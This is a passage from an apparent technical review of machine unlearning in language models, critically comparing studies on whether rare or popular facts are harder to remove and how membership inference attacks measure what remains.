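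Circuits for easy facts ran mostly through the early and middle layers and relied on a few connections that many facts shared. Circuits for hard facts used more varied connections, closer to the output. The scores had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02). The method for finding the reference facts used gradient difference, which partly explains why the scores predict how hard facts are to unlearn with gradient difference. The gap between easy and hard facts was at least as large for NPO, SimNPO and a fourth method, which is better evidence that the scores predict difficulty.

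Cheng and colleagues' result shows that frequency is at best one of several causes of difficulty, and that two facts with the same number of exposures can differ a good deal in how hard they are to unlearn. Repetition might turn an easy circuit into a hard one by giving a fact more routes to the output, but this remains a guess because they didn't vary repetition.

### How rare the rare texts were

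Because Krishnan and colleagues used random assignment, they can conclude that repeating a biography in new templates caused more of it to survive the same unlearning procedure. It is less clear whether this applies to facts a model has read only once or twice.

| Unlearning experiment | Exposures, least-seen texts | Exposures, most-seen texts | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | at least 100 | at least 1,000 | 210 million |
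| Baluta and colleagues | about 1 | about 100 | 220 million |
| Wu and colleagues (Llama 2 and Gemma 2) | 5 to 8 | 15 to 24 | 7 billion |
| Wei, Godbole and colleagues | 256 | 256 | 8 billion |

Krishnan and colleagues' low-count facts are rare only compared with the high-count ones, because a model that sees a biography a hundred times has ample opportunity to memorize it. Baluta and colleagues included texts seen about once, but they used a small translation model and did not test it with questions about facts.

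Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on texts planted different numbers of times, but tested unlearning only on those planted 256 times, to hold the strength of memorization constant. They used RMU and two other methods to try to remove half of those texts while keeping the other half. The target was the standard model's performance on the half to be removed. No method reached it without also worsening the model's performance on the planted texts it should have kept. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the test on texts planted 1, 4, 16 and 64 times, although there may be little to unlearn from texts planted only once.

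Another limitation of invented facts is that their details are drawn at random, so, like the weight of the bell, they can't be inferred from other knowledge. This helps isolate the effect of repetition, but even the high-count biographies are common only by count, whereas a model could also infer the capital of France from other facts. In Krishnan and colleagues' biographies, the only detail that could be inferred was the city where a person worked, which followed from the employer because each company had a fixed location. The researchers left the city out of the unlearning tests because the models had learned it less well.

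## Studies of real-world facts ranked by popularity

The facts that developers want to remove from a commercial model were usually learned in pretraining, where nobody controlled how often each fact appeared. Three studies therefore ranked real facts by how common they are and tried to unlearn the most and least common ones. All three conclude that common facts are harder to remove. Their results mostly support this for models that learned the facts in pretraining. When the researchers first fine-tuned a model on the facts, common facts were harder to remove in some results and rare facts were harder in others.

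### Counting facts in the training data

After their experiment with invented biographies, Krishnan and colleagues tested unlearning on OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public training data. They collected questions about country capitals, book authors and a mixture of other subjects from Wikipedia. They divided each collection into three equal groups by how often the subject and the answer appear close together in the training data. They then unlearned up to 100 facts from either the top or the bottom group, using the middle group as the retain set.

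| Facts | Median count, bottom group | Median count, top group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed questions | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

They tested the unlearned models with reworded versions of the questions and with a true-or-false test. In the true-or-false test, they showed the model ten worked examples followed by a target question with its correct answer, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False".

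For the same loss of general ability, the model kept more of its accuracy on reworded questions about frequent facts than about infrequent ones. Even when accuracy on frequent facts fell, the true-or-false score stayed above 99%, so a model might fail to name the capital of France but still mark "Paris" as correct. Both scores fell further for infrequent facts.

The true-or-false test is a rough measure. The correct response for every target fact is "True", so a model that tends to answer "True" scores well without having learned any of the facts. One of the ten worked examples is also mislabeled: it marks "No" as a false answer to whether sharks are mammals. These flaws affect frequent and infrequent facts alike, so they probably don't explain the gap between them, but they make the 99% figure hard to interpret.

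Krishnan and colleagues write that infrequent facts fell further on both tests in all their experiments. In the plot captions for book authors, however, they report a larger drop for infrequent facts only on the reworded questions under gradient ascent, only on the true-or-false test under refusal training, and on neither test under SimNPO. The ratio between the groups is smallest for book authors, which might explain the weaker effect. The results for capitals are the most convincing, because every question has the same form and the captions report the effect under all three methods.

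"Infrequent" is also relative here. The typical bottom-group book appears near its author's name 124 times, whereas the weight of the village bell appears once. The bottom group even includes well-known books such as *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which has a count of 128, presumably because few people write out the full title. A model has many more than 128 chances to learn who wrote *Othello*. In the mixed collection, the top group includes questions such as which continent Canada is in, while the bottom group includes the publisher of a pinball video game. The two groups therefore differ in how easy the answers are to guess, as well as in how often they appear.

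### Unlearning from a pretrained model

Few models have public training data, so other researchers have to estimate how common a fact is. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built DUET, a benchmark of 28,600 questions from Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They scored each fact's popularity by adding up the Wikipedia links of its subject and answer. They kept only questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 already answered more or less correctly, so that there was something to remove.

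Their main experiments use 9,600 questions about cities. The forget sets are the 482 least popular and the 482 most popular facts, and 500 other facts serve to measure collateral damage. The main measure, ROUGE-L, compares the words in the model's answer with those in the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second language model also judged whether the answers were accurate. These are the results for the pretrained model, without any fine-tuning on the facts:

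| Method | Rare: word overlap | Rare: judged accuracy | Popular: word overlap | Popular: judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Gradient difference | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Trying to unlearn popular facts raised the model's word-overlap scores on them. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as extra training on familiar knowledge, but judged accuracy fell under every method, which doesn't fit that explanation. Unlearning seems more likely to have changed how the model phrased its answers. If the model started giving shorter answers, closer in form to the reference, word overlap could rise even as more answers became wrong.

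Gradient ascent still reduced judged accuracy more for rare facts, removing 37% of the model's initial accuracy on them compared with 12% for popular facts. The correct answers to rare questions also fell further in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, from 9th on average before unlearning to 230th afterwards. For popular questions, they fell only from 34th to 42nd.

However, unlearning rare facts also did more damage to the facts the model should have kept. When the researchers used gradient ascent, judged accuracy on those facts fell by 20% after unlearning rare facts and by 10% after unlearning popular ones. The same settings changed the model more when the facts were rare, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage removing the popular facts equally well would do.

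One reason for the difference could be that gradient ascent starts slowly on facts the model is sure of. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, and $z$ is the raw score from which it calculates that probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p.$$

The gradient is only 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 but 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, so settings that did almost nothing at first can begin to do serious damage as the probability falls. Optimizers that rescale gradients would weaken this effect. Borisiuk and colleagues didn't test for it, but it would fit their observation that the range of usable settings for pretrained models is narrow.

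### When the model barely knows the rare facts

UNLamb, the benchmark that Borisiuk and colleagues built for *The Silence of the Facts*, contains 11,600 questions ranked by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. Before any fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of the questions and 0.05 on the least popular 15%. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.10 and 0.01. These low scores are a serious problem for testing unlearning, because a model can't lose knowledge it never had. Anyone who tried to unlearn the rare facts at this stage would have had almost nothing to remove, and could easily have mistaken the low score afterwards for success.

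Borisiuk and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model for five passes over all 11,600 question-and-answer pairs before unlearning. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same rare facts from 0.05 to 0.97, and its score on the popular ones to nearly 1. It also changed what the experiment measures, because the model learned almost all of its rare knowledge from five passes over one question-and-answer pair per fact, the same pair that the researchers then used for unlearning. The model already knew about half of the popular facts from pretraining text, which stated them in many wordings. Fine-tuning gave both groups the same additional exposure, which narrowed the relative difference in exposure between them but did not remove it.

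Even after fine-tuning, the smaller models didn't learn the rare facts well. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 on the rarest tenth of facts, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.21. Borisiuk and colleagues accept that this makes the unlearning results for those models hard to interpret.

DUET reduces the problem by filtering out facts the model gets wrong, but the filter is loose. It keeps an answer if a language model rates it similar enough in meaning to the correct one. After filtering but before unlearning, the judge rated only 58% of the rare answers accurate. Filtering also produces an unusual sample of rare facts. If a model gets few of the obscure facts in a database right, those few probably appear more often than their popularity suggests or are easy to guess.

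The clearest evidence on UNLamb that popular facts are harder to remove comes from Google's Gemma 7B. After fine-tuning, the model scored 0.46 on the rarest tenth of facts and 0.91 on the most popular tenth. Gradient ascent then lowered the rare score to 0.25 but the popular score only to 0.85. As with DUET, part of this gap arises because the procedure changed the model more overall when it targeted rare facts. The retain score fell from 0.50 to 0.40 in that case, and stayed at 0.50 when the procedure targeted popular facts.

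RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations, allows a better comparison because it had a strong effect on both rare and popular facts. In this model, it was less effective at removing popular facts and lowered the retain score more. The target score fell by 30% and the retain score by 24% when the targets were rare facts, compared with 19% and 36% for popular facts.

### Fine-tuned models that forget popular facts more

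The fine-tuned Llama models behaved differently. The table gives word-overlap scores for the 8-billion-parameter models in both benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the unlearning settings were the same for rare and popular facts.

| Benchmark and method | Rare facts | Retain set | Popular facts | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, no unlearning | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| DUET, gradient ascent | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
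| DUET, gradient difference | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| DUET, NPO | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| UNLamb, no unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| UNLamb, gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| UNLamb, gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| UNLamb, NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| UNLamb, RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

On DUET, all three methods removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, and removing the popular facts did more collateral damage. Accuracy as scored by the judge showed the same pattern, falling after gradient ascent to 0.51 on rare facts and 0.26 on popular ones. However, the overview diagram in *Anatomy of Unlearning* describes popular facts in fine-tuned models as slower to forget. The paper's text limits this claim to low learning rates, and the narrower claim is easier to reconcile with the table.

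Whether popular facts are harder to unlearn therefore depends on what we hold constant. With the same settings, the fine-tuned DUET model forgot popular facts more than rare ones. But when the amount of forgetting was about equal, removing popular facts lowered the retain score more. Gradient ascent brought the score on rare facts down to 0.35 and lowered the retain score by 0.06, while NPO brought the score on popular facts down to 0.36 and lowered the retain score by 0.14. This second comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two methods.

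In the same kind of comparison on UNLamb, popular facts were easier to remove cleanly. NPO lowered the model's score on popular facts to 0.41 and its retain score to 0.83. Among methods with a similar retain score, gradient ascent did best on rare facts, leaving them at 0.63 and the retain set at 0.87. Borisiuk and colleagues also name the best method for each group when the forget set is 15% of the data. Gradient ascent with a reduced learning rate brought popular facts to 0.50 with 0.84 retained, while gradient difference brought rare facts to 0.45 with 0.73 retained. The rare facts ended up slightly lower, but with almost twice the damage to retained knowledge. These figures are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that rare facts are easier to remove cleanly.

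That conclusion depends heavily on gradient ascent at a single learning rate, which reduced the retain score to 0.41 when the target was popular facts. The results were very sensitive to the learning rate. When the researchers used gradient ascent to unlearn the rarest 15% of facts, a rate of 0.00001 caused hardly any unlearning, with a score of 0.94 on those facts and a retain score of 0.99. Doubling the rate to 0.00002 ruined the model, reducing the two scores to 0.02 and 0.04. A fair comparison would tune the settings for each group separately and plot forgetting against collateral damage.

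DUET's additional experiments don't settle the matter:

- The researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights, instead of the small set of added weights they used elsewhere. Gradient ascent then lowered popular facts from 1.00 to 0.44 and left rare ones at 0.99.
- On facts from a balanced mixture of subjects, the fine-tuned model's scores after unlearning were 0.46 to 0.48 for popular facts and 0.65 to 0.67 for rare ones, with almost equal retain scores. The pretrained model's scores were higher for popular facts than for rare ones.
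- UNDIAL is a method that trains a model to imitate its own outputs with the unwanted answer made less likely. At the learning rate used in the table, it left popular facts at 0.87 and rare ones at 0.65 in the fine-tuned model, and barely affected the retain set.
- In a fine-tuned Gemma model, gradient difference and NPO left popular facts above 0.96 and reduced rare ones to 0.34 or less. Gradient ascent removed the popular facts completely, along with most of the retain set.

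The direction of popularity's effect changes with the model and the method. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret all of these results as one consistent effect, but a simpler reading is that popular facts respond differently to unlearning than rare ones and are not always harder to remove.

It is unclear why the fine-tuned Llama models forgot popular facts so readily. Popular facts might share more answers with one another, so that making "France" less likely on one question would make it less likely on many. In UNLamb, Borisiuk and colleagues separately tested retained facts that share an answer or a subject with the forget set. After they unlearned popular facts by gradient ascent, the score fell to 0.56 on facts with a shared answer, 0.41 on the retain set as a whole, and 0.32 on facts with a shared subject. So shared answers don't seem to be the main cause of the damage to retained facts,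 though facts about one famous subject may well be hard to separate from one another.

### What popularity measures

These studies use page views and link counts to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this approach by counting how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train newer OLMo models. For each type, they took the 200 names with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest from a random sample of 5,000. The rank correlation between Wikipedia page views and training counts averaged 0.76.

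This correlation is high mostly because the two groups are so far apart. A measure that separated them perfectly but ranked the names at random within each group would have a correlation of 0.75. Among the 200 most frequent names, the correlation was 0.41. Among the 200 least frequent, it was 0.10, and for places it was −0.02. Page views can therefore distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones, which is enough to compare the two ends of a ranking. They are nearly useless for estimating whether an obscure place appears in ten documents or a thousand, the range in which a model goes from being unable to recall a fact to recalling it reliably.

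Page views also predict how familiar a subject is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 language models assign to subjects' names. The correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models, so the same list of "rare" subjects may be much less familiar to one model than to another.

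All of these correlations concern names, not particular facts about the things named. DUET's score has a further problem because it adds the popularity of the answer to that of the subject. Largely because France is popular, the fact that Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, belongs to France scores 2,445, slightly more than the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Borisiuk and colleagues checked their ranking against another language model's estimates of each fact's prominence and report a correlation of about 82% for cities. That figure appears to be an overlap rather than a correlation, since 395 of the 482 facts in the set stayed the same between two versions of the ranking.

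### City facts and dangerous details

Questions about rare facts in these benchmarks can also be easy to answer. Borisiuk and colleagues' examples of rare facts in DUET include that Thomas Bramwell Welch founded the company Welch's and that cowpunk is a kind of punk music. A model that had forgotten both facts could still work out much of each answer from the question. Similarly, a model can often guess a town's country from its name. Unlike the weight of the village bell, these rare facts can be partly inferred from the question.

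A dangerous detail may be a temperature, a concentration or one step in a long procedure. Such details usually have many plausible values, and a nearly correct answer can be useless, or useful enough to do harm. A score based on matching words or similar meaning would handle both cases badly. DUET's filter would also exclude any detail the model couldn't recall when asked directly, even if it could complete the original passage. Because UNLamb ranks facts by the page views of their subjects, an anthrax measurement reported in a single paper would count as popular.

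## What membership inference shows about rare and common data

The popularity studies tested whether a model could still answer questions about a fact. Membership inference, the main check on the retraining standard, tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The most direct claim that unlearning works less well on rare data comes from a membership inference study, *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025). It found that deleted emails with rare phone codes leaked at least 20% more than randomly chosen deleted emails in most comparisons. But much of that gap existed before unlearning, and part of it comes from how the study calculated leakage.

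### How the attacks work

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a text, which is its average surprise per token. For a text $x$ with $T$ tokens,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Training lowers this loss, so the attacker picks a threshold and labels every text below it a member of the training data. But some texts are easy for any model, and a text's difficulty doesn't depend on whether it was in the training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the attack's many false positives to this. A page that names Paris as the capital of France will have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, while the sentence about the village bell may have a fairly high loss even after training.

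A variant called the zlib attack divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, which roughly corrects for repetition. *Min-K%* averages the loss over only the tokens the model rated least probable, typically the lowest 20%. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gave very low probability. Suppose a sentence about the bell has ten tokens. Nine have a loss of 0.5 each, and "412" has a loss of 6 in a model that never trained on the newsletter and 3 in one that did. Training on the newsletter lowers the average loss over the whole sentence from 1.05 to 0.75, but over the two least probable tokens it lowers the average from 3.25 to 1.75.

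The *likelihood-ratio attack* measures each text's difficulty directly. The attacker trains many reference models, about half of them on data that include the text and half on data that don't, and records each model's loss on it. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to the losses in each group and calculates how well the target model's loss fits the two distributions:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x))}.$$

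Suppose the reference models trained on the newsletter average a loss of 2.4 on the bell sentence, the others average 3.0, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.5, the ratio is about 20, which is good evidence that the newsletter was in its training data. For a page about Paris, the two averages might be 1.00 and 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A target loss of 0.98 gives a ratio of 1.03, which is almost no evidence either way.

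This is nearly the same comparison as the memorization score, but with loss in place of accuracy. If including a text in the training data barely changes the model's loss on it, even the strongest attack can't detect that the text was included. In theory, then, texts with no closely similar texts in the data should be the most exposed. Testing this on the largest models is impractical because the attack can require hundreds of reference models.

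### What an average can hide

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Suppose an attack identifies 10 out of 1,000 members with certainty and can only guess about the other 990. Its AUC is

$$0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.505.$$

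A developer who looked only at that number would conclude that the attack doesn't work, although it fully exposes ten texts. Privacy researchers therefore also report how many members an attack finds when it may wrongly flag only a tiny share of non-members, such as 0.1%. At that rate, this attack finds about 11 of the 1,000 members, while guessing would find one.

Choosing the forget set at random in unlearning experiments can similarly hide failures to unlearn unusual texts, because a random sample will contain few of them and poor results on those few would hardly change the average.

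### How reliable the attacks are on large models

Early studies of membership inference on pretrained language models reported AUCs of around 0.8. Many of them used articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer articles as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognizing newer topics. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, which never query the model, did far better than the published attacks on the same benchmarks.

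The results were much worse when both groups came from the same source. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported AUCs of 0.516 on Wikipedia and 0.512 on medical papers for a model with 12 billion parameters. One reason is that non-members share phrases with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members, and 41% of those in the medical ones, also appeared there. When the researchers kept only non-members with little overlap, the AUCs rose to 0.666 and 0.792. Common knowledge is therefore especially hard for these attacks, because a page the model never trained on can closely resemble many that it did train on.

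These results left open whether the attacks were too weak or whether there was little to detect in pretrained models. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on about 50 million web texts. When models were trained for one pass through the data and each attack used 128 reference models, the likelihood-ratio attack beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with size.

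Repeated passes over the training texts made the attack much stronger. When a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. Many unlearning experiments fine-tune a model on the same texts several times, so membership inference will tend to look more reliable in them than it would for knowledge learned in ordinary pretraining.

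Hayes and colleagues also found that the most exposed texts tended to be longer and to contain more uncommon words, and that texts from late in training were more exposed than earlier ones. The finding about uncommon words fits the theory, but a rare fact, such as the bell's weight, can be stated entirely in common words.

The attack's chance of recognizing a typical training text also varied across the 64 target models, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The average chance was 54%, and for many texts it was above 60%. Whether an attack detects a particular text can therefore depend on chance details of training, such as the order of the data.

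Tests on larger models show the same pattern. On their 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that four simple attacks were close to guessing on texts planted once and nearly perfect on texts planted 64 times. This is consistent with the prediction that rare texts are more exposed, because that prediction is about removing one document while the others stay. The Hubble test used texts that were never planted as non-members, so it compared all 64 copies with none.

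In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where they could, by quality and date, and discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best average AUC was 0.68. The zlib attack, one of the simplest, reached that average but scored only 0.59 on pretraining data. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and leveled off after that. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42. An evaluator who compares a forget set with poorly matched texts could therefore get a badly misleading result.

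### Emails with rare area codes

Wei, Li and colleagues worked mainly with the Enron collection, 535,703 emails from the failed energy company. They defined rarity by the area code in a phone number. Houston's code, 713, occurs 135,307 times in the collection, while Allentown's, 484, occurs once. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for five passes over 10,000 short extracts and then tried to unlearn 100 of them. They used three forget sets:

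- The *random* set contained randomly chosen emails with phone numbers.
- The *canary* set contained the same emails, but with every area code changed to 484.
- The *minority* set contained real emails with the least frequent area codes.

To measure leakage, they ran an attack that tries to separate the forget set from ordinary test emails, once on the unlearned model and once on a model retrained without the forget set. Their measure, PrivLeak, is the relative difference between the two AUCs:

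$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Zero means that the attack does equally well on both models. A positive value means that the unlearned model still treats the forget set as familiar, and a negative value means that unlearning has gone too far. For the random set, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.533 before unlearning and 0.448 on the retrained model, so

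$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{0.533 - 0.448}{0.448} = 0.190.$$

The researchers repeated the experiment with rare email domains, rare years in court judgments, Llama 2, and the zlib and Min-K% attacks. In most cases, PrivLeak was at least 20% larger for the canary and minority sets than for the random set. They conclude that standard evaluations underestimate the privacy risk to people whose data are unusual.

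That conclusion is sound for the risk that remains after unlearning. It doesn't follow that rare data are harder to unlearn, because the sets started from different levels. These are the GPT-2 results for the loss attack and gradient ascent:

| | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before unlearning | 0.533 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| AUC after gradient ascent | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.355 |
| AUC of the retrained model | 0.448 | 0.414 | 0.315 |
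| PrivLeak before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| PrivLeak after gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Reduction in PrivLeak | 53% | 51% | 63% |

Gradient ascent removed a similar share of the leakage from the random and canary sets, and a larger share from the minority set. The canary set leaked 49% more than the random set before unlearning and 57% more afterwards, so almost all of that gap was there from the start. For the minority set, the gap shrank from 79% to 42%. With the other two attacks, the minority set leaked 7% and 13% more than the random set after gradient ascent.

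The larger reduction for the minority set came with more damage to the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.7 to 14.1 when the researchers unlearned the minority set, but only to 13.2 for the other two sets. Borisiuk and colleagues similarly found that the same settings changed the model more when the facts were rare. If perplexity had risen equally for all three sets, the minority set might not have shown a larger reduction.

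Other methods gave a mixed picture:

| Method | Reduction, random | Reduction, canary | Reduction, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Retraining only the last three layers | 86% | 72% | 64% |
| SCRUB | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| Gradient difference | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Retraining the last three layers best supports the view that rare data resist unlearning, since it left clearly more leakage in the canary and minority sets. But it also raised perplexity to about 24, so the model became much worse overall. Gradient difference removed almost nothing from any set, probably because the researchers gave the forget loss a weight of only 0.001. Its final scores are 48% and 79% higher for the canary and minority sets, but these mostly reflect leakage that was already in the original model.

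The same is true of Langevin unlearning, which adds noise during both training and unlearning. Wei, Li and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise between privacy and usefulness. Its final PrivLeak scores on GPT-2 were low, at 0.093, 0.144 and 0.157, but a model trained with the same noise already scored 0.097, 0.152 and 0.170 before unlearning. The noise in training provided most of the protection, and the unlearning steps lowered the scores by only 5% to 8%.

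### The formula and the canaries

PrivLeak divides by the retrained model's AUC, which exaggerates the gap for the minority set. The retrained model never trained on these emails, and their rare area codes give them a high loss. Its AUC on them is therefore low, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger score. After gradient ascent, the AUC was 0.040 above the retrained model's for both the random set and the minority set, so the difference in PrivLeak (0.089 for the random set and 0.127 for the minority set) comes entirely from the denominator.

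The effect is larger with rare email domains. Before unlearning, the minority set had a PrivLeak of 1.145 and the random set 0.303, almost a fourfold difference. Their AUCs were 0.189 and 0.129 above those of the retrained models, so by that measure the minority set leaked only about 1.5 times as much. Dividing these differences by the distance between the retrained model's AUC and a perfect 1 gives nearly equal scores of 0.226 and 0.225. None of these scales is obviously the right one, so a claim such as "20% more leakage" depends heavily on which one is used.

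The canary set is better evidence because it differs from the random set only in its area codes. Its AUC before unlearning was 0.117 above the retrained model's, compared with 0.085 for the random set, so it leaked more even without the division. In the first row of the table of AUCs, the original models had fitted the two sets equally well, with AUCs of 0.533 and 0.531, but the retrained model fitted the canaries less well. This suggests that the canaries leaked more because training had a larger effect on how well the model fitted them, as the theory predicts for text that can't be inferred from the rest of the data.

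The 100 canaries all used area code 484, so they are still not 100 separate rare facts. The code appeared at least 100 times in each pass through the data, and unlearning had to remove all 100 examples together. This task is closer to deleting a small topic than to deleting the only source for the bell's weight. The experiment also measures how common an area code is, not how common the full phone number is. A Houston resident's number might appear in a single email, even though its first three digits appear in more than a hundred thousand places.

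Each set also has only 100 texts, so the researchers did not report how many members an attack finds at a 1% false-positive rate, because that figure would depend on only a few texts. Their study of overlooked individuals therefore relies on averages within each group. They used a single random seed, so small differences between AUCs could be due to chance. The gap before unlearning is more convincing because it recurred across models and datasets.

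### When unlearning goes too far

On Llama 2, gradient ascent overshot badly. PrivLeak for the loss attack went from 0.060 to −0.562 on the random set, from 0.242 to −0.430 on the canary set, and from 0.172 to −0.464 on the minority set. By this measure, all three sets looked far less like training data than they would have with a retrained model.

This doesn't protect the deleted emails, because an attacker can reverse the rule and look for texts with an unusually high loss. On the random set, the AUC fell from 0.614 to 0.253, so the reversed attack would have an AUC of 0.747, higher than the ordinary attack had before unlearning. The model was also useless by then, since its perplexity had risen from about 9.5 to more than two billion. The AUC overshot 0.5 the most on the random set, but we can learn little about rarity by comparing the three sets when the whole model has collapsed.

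A model can also overshoot without collapsing. When the researchers used gradient difference on Llama 2 to unlearn emails with rare domains, perplexity rose only from 4.8 to 6.2. The AUC of the loss attack fell to 0.064, while on the retrained model it was 0.356. A reversed attack would pick out the deleted emails almost perfectly. (Reversing the rule on the retrained model would also beat guessing, with an AUC of 0.644, because emails with rare domains differ from ordinary ones whether or not a model trained on them.)

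*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) points out that after unlearning, an attacker may want to know whether someone had a text removed, since a removal request reveals that the text was in the training data. The paper tests 11 unlearning methods on TOFU. Gradient difference and RMU removed the target knowledge thoroughly, but their outputs on the forget set were abnormal enough to reveal the deletion. NPO passed the leakage test but lost too much of the knowledge it should have kept.

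*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that an attacker who has the models from before and after unlearning can identify deleted data better by comparing them than by using standard membership inference on the original model. If a developer unlearned a single hazardous paper from a model that people had already downloaded, this comparison might help someone identify the paper.

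### What a "not a member" result means

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the almanac page about Paris, and an attack then classifies the page as "not a member". The result may be correct, but the model will still answer "Paris". If the attack instead classifies the page as a "member", it could be responding to phrases that the page shares with others, much as it flagged typical photographs that Zhao and colleagues' retrained classifier had never seen. For common knowledge, neither result is much evidence of whether the model knows the fact.

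For a rare text, the result can be more informative because few other sources could explain the model's behavior. But the attack must first be able to detect the text. The table below gives the chance that unlearning did nothing when the attack classifies a biography as "not a member" afterward. It uses the loss attack's AUCs on the biographies that Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted in their 8-billion-parameter model. The calculation assumes that unlearning either did nothing or removed the text's effect completely, with equal probability. It also assumes that the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the threshold lies halfway between the two averages.

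| Copies in training | AUC | Chance that unlearning did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.652 | 39% |
| 16 | 0.897 | 19% |
| 64 | 1.0 | near 0% |

For a biography that appeared once, the result barely changes the initial 50%. At 64 copies, it almost rules out complete failure. An evaluator should therefore also run the attack before unlearning. If the attack doesn't flag a text before unlearning, a negative result afterwards is no evidence of removal. Testing many rare texts together can reveal a weak effect, but the result applies to the group and could hide a few texts that are still exposed.

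Even a reliable membership inference result applies to the text as a whole. Suppose the parish newsletter has 500 tokens, and unlearning raises the loss on "412" from 1 to 6. The average loss then rises by only 0.01, too little for a loss attack to detect, although the model may well have forgotten the bell's weight. Unlearning could also raise the loss on all the other words but not on the number, and the attack could then indicate forgetting although the model can still produce the weight. Wei, Li and colleagues reduced this problem by cutting each email to three sentences, chosen from around the phone number where there was one. A long chemistry paper would need similar trimming around a hazardous temperature or concentration.

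Detecting a text is also different from getting a model to produce it, because a model can retain enough of a trace for detection without being likely to reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack most strongly classified as members of the training data, of which 713 were members. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most extractable member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating those 50 tokens.

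Membership inference can also miss a text whose facts the model can still produce. Shi and colleagues note that most attacks respond to exact wording, not meaning. The Hubble models trained on paraphrases, for example, didn't depend on one exact wording. Unlearning could likewise make the newsletter's sentence about the bell look like text the model wasn't trained on, while the model still answers "412 kilograms" when asked the bell's weight. Membership inference on the newsletter would miss this remaining fact, which a direct question would reveal.

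## What behavioral tests show about rare and common knowledge

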